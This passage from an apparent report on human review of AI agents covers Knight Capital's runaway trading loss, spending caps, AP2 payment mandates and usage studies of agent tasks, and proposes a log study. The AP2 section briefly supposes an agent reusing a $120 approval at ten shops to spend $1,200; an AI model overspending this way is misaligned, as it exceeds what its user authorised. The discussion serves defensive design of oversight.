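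Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem. It didn't display the limits, and its figures were late when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly identify the source. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which activated the old function on those too. Knight had also received 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

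Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined positions. A 7% loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000. Part of Knight's loss may have come from its own trades moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Paper trading at recorded prices would have missed those movements. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

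Knight's failure is strong evidence that a limit should block orders automatically, without relying on someone to notice a breach. But the failure was a runaway loop, the kind of fault that a limit catches most easily.

### Losses that stay within the limits

An agent with poor judgement can lose money steadily while staying within every cap. In the earlier example, the agent can buy $50,000 of shares with five $10,000 orders and sell them with five more in a minute, without exceeding its caps on order size and position. If each round trip loses 0.2% to fees and price differences, the agent loses $100 a minute, or $39,000 over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day.

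A daily loss cap of $2,000 would stop this after 20 minutes. It would also stop a sound strategy during a brief dip, and it can't guarantee a price for shares the agent still holds.

The six models on Kalshi together lost $14,368 over 2,916 trades, or just under $5 a trade. The 15% cap kept any one market from emptying an account, as intended, but every account still lost at least 16%. A reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with a typical trade, but the problem would have been much easier to see in a week's trades.

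High fees make frequent trading worse. In the token market that Barton and colleagues studied, each trade cost 2.3%. An agent that ten times bought a token with its whole balance and then sold it all would have lost 37%, even if the price had never changed (1 − 0.977²⁰).

Limiting each agent's trades also doesn't set a limit for the group. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. They hadn't communicated, but each purchase raised the trading volume that the others could see. If each had spent $1,000, they would have put more than $1.5 million into one token without any user approving more than $1,000. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. People follow one another into and out of investments too, but the agents' shared model and similar prompts probably made the effect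 stronger.

Some trades are wrong whatever their size. A trader can use small orders to mislead others about demand, which is why RTS 6 requires separate surveillance for market manipulation.

### Approving a basket or the conditions for one

Shoppers face a similar choice between approving an action and approving a limit. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, uses mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations that shops and payment companies can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two modes.

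| | User approves a finished basket | User approves conditions |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The exact purchase and payment | A set of constraints on a future purchase |
| Who signs the final basket | The user | The agent, using its own key |
| What the shop checks | That the user approved this basket | That the basket meets the conditions the user approved |
| What the user doesn't yet know | Whether the payment will succeed | Which acceptable basket the agent will choose |

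An AP2 overview uses the older names Cart Mandate for the first kind of approval and Intent Mandate for the second. A Cart Mandate works like the purchase confirmations that browser agents request. An Intent Mandate lets the agent buy while the user is asleep, which is useful for concert tickets that sell out within minutes.

In both modes, the screen where the user gives consent must run on ordinary code, not a language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must also check the conditions, and anyone who defines a new type of condition has to supply a method for evaluating it. A user could ask for "running shoes, size 9, under $120" but could not add "comfortable" as a condition, so the agent might buy a $119 pair that meets every condition and hurts the user's feet. If the user had seen the finished basket, they might have recognised the shoes and refused.

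A mandate can also fail to limit total spending. If an agent used the same $120 approval at ten shops, it could spend $1,200 without breaking the price condition at any of them. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another such mandate unless the previous attempt ended in a rejection, and recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A shop that sees only its own sale can't tell whether the agent has already bought shoes elsewhere. The company that supplies the payment details is better placed to keep a running total, as a broker must for its customers.

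## How much of agents' work depends on live replies

Branching plans, review rounds and spending limits all take effort, so it matters how many tasks need them. The most useful figure would be the share of agents' tasks with at least one step that has to wait for a real reply. Usage studies from 2025 and 2026 count other things, such as tool calls, downloads or topics.

A second figure would weight each task by its value. Suppose a company's agents complete 90 coding tasks worth $20 each and ten negotiations worth $500 each, and only the negotiations depend on live replies. They make up 10% of the tasks but 74% of the value ($5,000 of $6,800).

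### A million tool calls

The closest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API, the interface other companies use to build products on its models. Claude labelled each call.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

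The 0.8% figure is about whether an action can be undone, which is a separate question from whether the next step needs a reply to it. The share of calls that depend on replies, and so can't be staged, could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%.

The 73% figure also doesn't mean that someone reviewed those calls before they took effect. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. Human involvement was less common in harder work, at 67% of calls for the most complex goals and 87% for the simplest.

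The study is also limited to one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests. Some of the financial trades may have been simulated, for example, and the company believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. Sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding sessions, in which an agent may edit files dozens of times.

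The biggest obstacle is that Anthropic could not reliably tell which API calls belonged to the same task. Seeing whether a step depends on a reply requires looking at two or more calls, so a study of single calls can't measure it.

### From calls to tasks

Even the share of tasks with an irreversible action is very uncertain. Suppose 1,000 tasks have 50 calls each, and 0.8% of the calls are irreversible. Those 400 irreversible calls could fill eight tasks, or there could be one in each of 400 tasks, so the share of tasks affected could be anywhere from 0.8% to 40%.

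In general, if every task has *n* calls and a share *p* of all calls is irreversible, then

*p ≤ share of tasks affected ≤ n × p*

up to a maximum of 100%. If irreversible calls occur independently at random, the share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Calls per task | Lowest share of tasks | Share if calls fall at random | Highest share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 27.5% | 32% |
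| 50 | 0.8% | 33.1% | 40% |
| 125 | 0.8% | 63.4% | 100% |

Forty calls is a reasonable figure for coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each user instruction led to about ten actions on average. Agents built on the API for other purposes may need far fewer or far more.

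Real tasks also differ in length. Suppose half of the 1,000 tasks are coding tasks with 95 calls each, and half are support tasks with five. The total is still 50,000 calls, and coding makes up 95% of them. If 400 of the support tasks end with an email to the customer and nothing else is irreversible, then 0.8% of calls are irreversible but 40% of tasks are affected. An ordinary mix of work can therefore produce the highest figure in the table. If the irreversible calls were all in a few unusually long tasks, the share of tasks affected could be below 0.8%.

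None of these percentages measures the share of tasks that depend on replies. In the example, the email is the last step, so all 400 support tasks could wait for review unless an earlier step needed the customer's answer.

### Does a task need the live internet?

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) counted whole tasks. Its September audit covered all 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. A coding agent first sorted the tasks by their use of the internet. Three people then independently judged whether each task required interacting with a live public service.

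All three agreed that 295 tasks (80%) did not and that 67 did. They disagreed about the other seven.

The 80% is a share of tasks that researchers wrote to test agents. Each task counts once, however often people need something like it, so the figure isn't a share of real use. ClawBench doesn't give that share either, because its researchers kept only tasks that suited their blocking method.

The audit also had a different purpose. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted tests that give consistent results, and live sites can change or block an agent. Their rule counts looking up today's weather on a public website as needing a live service, although the agent could do it before review without affecting anyone. It doesn't count ordering shoes from a benchmark's own copy of a shop, although the same order at a real shop would need live replies. They kept the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark,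 because it provides its own web applications.

The method is still a useful precedent. The three reviewers gave the same answer for 98% of the tasks, so people can apply a clear rule about live services consistently. Reviewers would probably agree less often about reply dependence, because they would have to imagine what the agent would have done after a different reply.

### The 2007 count of system calls

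Programmers working on transactional memory once needed a similar figure. They had several proposals for handling actions a transaction couldn't undo, but little evidence of how often each would work. In 2007, Baugh and Zilles's *An Analysis of I/O And Syscalls In Critical Sections* looked at what existing programs did.

They recorded the system calls made by the database server MySQL and the web browser Firefox. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as to read a file or send data. They counted only calls made inside critical sections, which are stretches of code that a program protects from interference by its other threads. Critical sections were the closest thing to transactions in programs of the time.

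Baugh and Zilles sorted the calls by what it would take to make them safe in a transaction:

- Some needed nothing, such as asking for the time. These made up over 70% of the calls in Firefox and under 10% in MySQL.
- Some changed only the operating system's own records, such as the current position in a file, which the program could restore.
- Some needed a second action to reverse them, such as deleting a newly created file.
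- A few had no adequate reversal at the level of the call, such as sending a network message. These made up about 7% of the calls in MySQL and a tiny share in Firefox.

Baugh and Zilles also checked whether the program could delay system calls until the end of the critical section. Only 0.71% of critical sections in Firefox and 0.02% in MySQL made any system calls, and they analysed the ones responsible for 90% of these cases. All of those in Firefox and over 96% of those in MySQL used the result of their first call later in the section, so delaying the call would rarely have worked, although reversing it usually would have.

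A study of agents could find the same pattern, with few tasks having external effects but most of those needing a reply. It should therefore report the number of tasks that need a reply both as a share of all tasks and as a share of tasks with external effects.

However, using a result is a looser test than reply dependence, because a program may only copy the value, as an agent copies a refund number into a notification. Most of the answers in the 2007 study also came from the same computer rather than from a counterparty. The 96% and 100% figures are evidence about deferring system calls and don't predict how much of agents' work depends on live replies.

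### What people use agents for

Available data on how agents are used comes mainly from the companies that sell them. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, a model read each session and chose the activity that best described it. The study covers October 2025 to April 2026 and leaves out automated use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified the browser-agent requests that 100,000 users of Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, made from July to October 2025. Productivity made up 36% of the requests, learning 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%.

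| Type of work | Share in the usage data | How well it can be staged |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, fixing and testing code | 56% of Claude Code sessions | Well, because the agent can edit a private copy |
| Exploring code or planning changes | 14% of Claude Code sessions | Mostly reading, so there is little to hold back |
| Data analysis and documents | 13% of Claude Code sessions | Well, up to the point of sending the result to someone |
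| Deploying and running software | 17% of Claude Code sessions | Partly, because the next change may depend on how a live system responds to the last one |
| Shopping | 10% of Comet requests | Searches need no staging, but a checkout needs live replies |
| Customer service, sales and finance | A few percent of Claude API calls each, at most | Drafts and analysis stage well, but conversations and trades don't |

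None of these studies measured how much work depends on live replies, so the last column is based on the tests from earlier sections. Comet's list of 90 tasks has no category for negotiation, the clearest example of such work.

Six of Comet's ten most common tasks were searching for information or summarising it, and none of the ten was sending, buying or booking. Help with exercises in online courses was the most common, at 9.4% of requests. Some of these exercises may depend on replies, for example if a quiz shows the next question only after the student submits an answer.

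Sites for contacting other people (email services, LinkedIn and messaging services) together accounted for 23% of requests, but the number of requests that depended on a reply could be much smaller. A request on an email site needn't involve sending anything, and the most common email task was searching the user's own messages.

The unit of measurement also makes a large difference. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, compared several datasets by occupation. These are the shares for computing and mathematical work:

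| What the dataset counts | Computing and mathematical work |
|---|---|
| The world's workers | 1.8% |
| Requests to Comet | 30.4% |
| Use of Anthropic's API | 51.7% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models | 58.0% |
| Downloads of published agent tools | 92.0% |

Stein also summarises a survey of 306 practitioners. Of the 69 who said where they deploy agents, 48% named technology and 44% named finance and banking, though finance makes up no more than a few percent of Anthropic's tool calls. The survey doesn't show that banks' agents need live replies, because a bank may use an agent only to read documents.

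### Code and documents, or live interaction?

One view of these figures is that deferred commit already suits most agent work. Code and documents dominate the data on coding agents, and searching and summarising are among the most common uses of browser agents. In this view, negotiation and trading are exceptions that shouldn't determine how companies design review for everything else.

The order in which agents work also supports this view. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) tracked tool calls throughout coding and data-analysis benchmarks. In several of the tests, reading and searching fell from 60–80% of calls in the first quarter of the work to almost none in the last, while editing and running commands rose to 80–100% by the end. An agent that finishes reading and searching before it changes anything can easily put its changes into one batch. But the benchmarks had no counterparties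 who might reply, so the pattern may not hold in a negotiation.

The opposing view is that these figures describe the first uses of a new technology, and that value and growth lie in work with other people. Stein's data seems to support this strongly. He classified 177,436 published agent tools and found that tools for taking action rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

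This evidence is weaker than it looks. Stein counts editing a file as an action, and most of the action tools support medium-stakes work of that kind. Downloads also don't show how often agents call a tool, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download data. The growth came mainly from general tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer, and the download figures don't show whether agents use them to place orders or fill in spreadsheets.

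There is better evidence that agents are spreading beyond programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex had more than five times as many weekly users in June 2026 as in January, with faster growth among non-developers. OpenAI's own employees, who can use Codex without limits, used it for tasks that included recruiting, sales and collaboration. Johnston and colleagues caution that OpenAI isn't typical of companies today, though it may indicate what heavier use will look like elsewhere.

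However, much work outside programming can also be staged for review. A recruiter might ask Codex to compare applications, which needs no outside reply, or to arrange interviews, which requires replies from candidates. Johnston and colleagues classify each request by the outcome the user wants, so their categories don't distinguish drafting a message to a candidate from exchanging several.

Tasks are also getting longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Longer tasks usually involve more calls, so at least one step is more likely to depend on a reply. But an agent may make hundreds of calls during a long coding task without contacting anyone.

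Deploying and running software, which often requires a response from a live system, grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions between October and April. Data analysis and writing, which rarely require one, grew more, from about 10% to 20%.

There is even less evidence about value. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose by 27% over the same period. The estimate rose by about 43% for building software and about 34% for running it, so the increase wasn't concentrated in the more interactive work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) inferred agent adoption from settings files on the code-sharing site GitHub and found higher adoption in better-paid occupations. The link was weaker after accounting for how much of each occupation's work current AI tools can do. A high wage also doesn't show whether an agent's task needs a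 reply, since a well-paid lawyer may ask an agent to negotiate a contract, which needs replies, or only to check one.

Usage data may also undercount tasks that depend on live replies, because people do the interactive part themselves. Yang and colleagues point out that users may delegate only part of a task. If an agent finds a flight and the user books it, the log contains only the search.

The first view is therefore well supported as a description of coding agents today. There is also good evidence that agents' work is spreading, but much of the new work may be as easy to stage for review as the old. Neither view has good evidence about value, because no figure here separates the value of tasks that depend on live replies from the value of other tasks.

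### A log study that could settle it

A study like Baugh and Zilles's could measure both shares directly. It would need complete records of tasks, so the companies that deploy agents are better placed to run it than a model provider that sees only separate calls.

1. **Sample tasks instead of calls.** The researchers draw tasks at random within each type of work, from several companies. A support case that lasts a week counts as one task, even if it involves ten separate sessions.
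2. **Find the external effects.** Tool labels like those of Kovalenko and Redchych would do much of this cheaply. Each tool needs an effect type, a flag for whether repeating a call is harmless, and a pattern showing which records it reads and writes. Browser tools still need a check of each call, because one click may open a page and the next may place an order.
3. **Look for possible replies.** Software searches for an external effect, followed by new information from the same counterparty and then another action. An example is an email to a supplier, a look at the supplier's answer, and an order.
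4. **Test whether the reply mattered.** The researchers rerun the agent from the moment the reply arrived, with its outside connections cut off. They give it the real reply in some runs and a plausible different one in others, then compare its next steps.
5. **Record what people did.** If a user made the phone call or placed the order, the researchers count the task separately as one that might depend on replies if the agent did all of it.
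6. **Estimate the value.** Freelance prices are one option, and the fee a customer paid is another. The researchers publish results for both, since the choice could change the answer.

The fourth step needs repeated runs because a model may act differently even when nothing has changed. If the agent chooses a different next step in 15% of reruns with the same reply and in 70% with another reply, the reply clearly matters. If the figures were 15% and 17%, the difference could easily be chance. For a sample of tasks, people should also judge whether the steps differ in substance, because two differently worded emails may make the same offer.

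To estimate a share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the study needs at most about 2,400 tasks of each type (0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.02)² = 2,401), or about 14,400 tasks across six types of work. Most would need no reruns, because software could rule out those that had no external effects. The estimates of value would need larger samples if a few expensive tasks made up most of the total.

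Repeating the study six months later would show the trend. If tasks that depend on replies made up less than a tenth of all tasks and less than a tenth of their total value, and neither share was rising, there would be a strong case for designing review around code and documents. If their share of the value was much higher than a tenth, or both shares were rising quickly, companies would have good reason to invest in other kinds of review.

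The results by type of work would be more useful to a company than the overall average. Suppose the study found that 5% of coding tasks and 60% of support tasks depend on replies. If a company's agents did 90% coding and 10% support, 10.5% of their tasks would depend on replies. If they did 20% coding and 80% support, 49% would.
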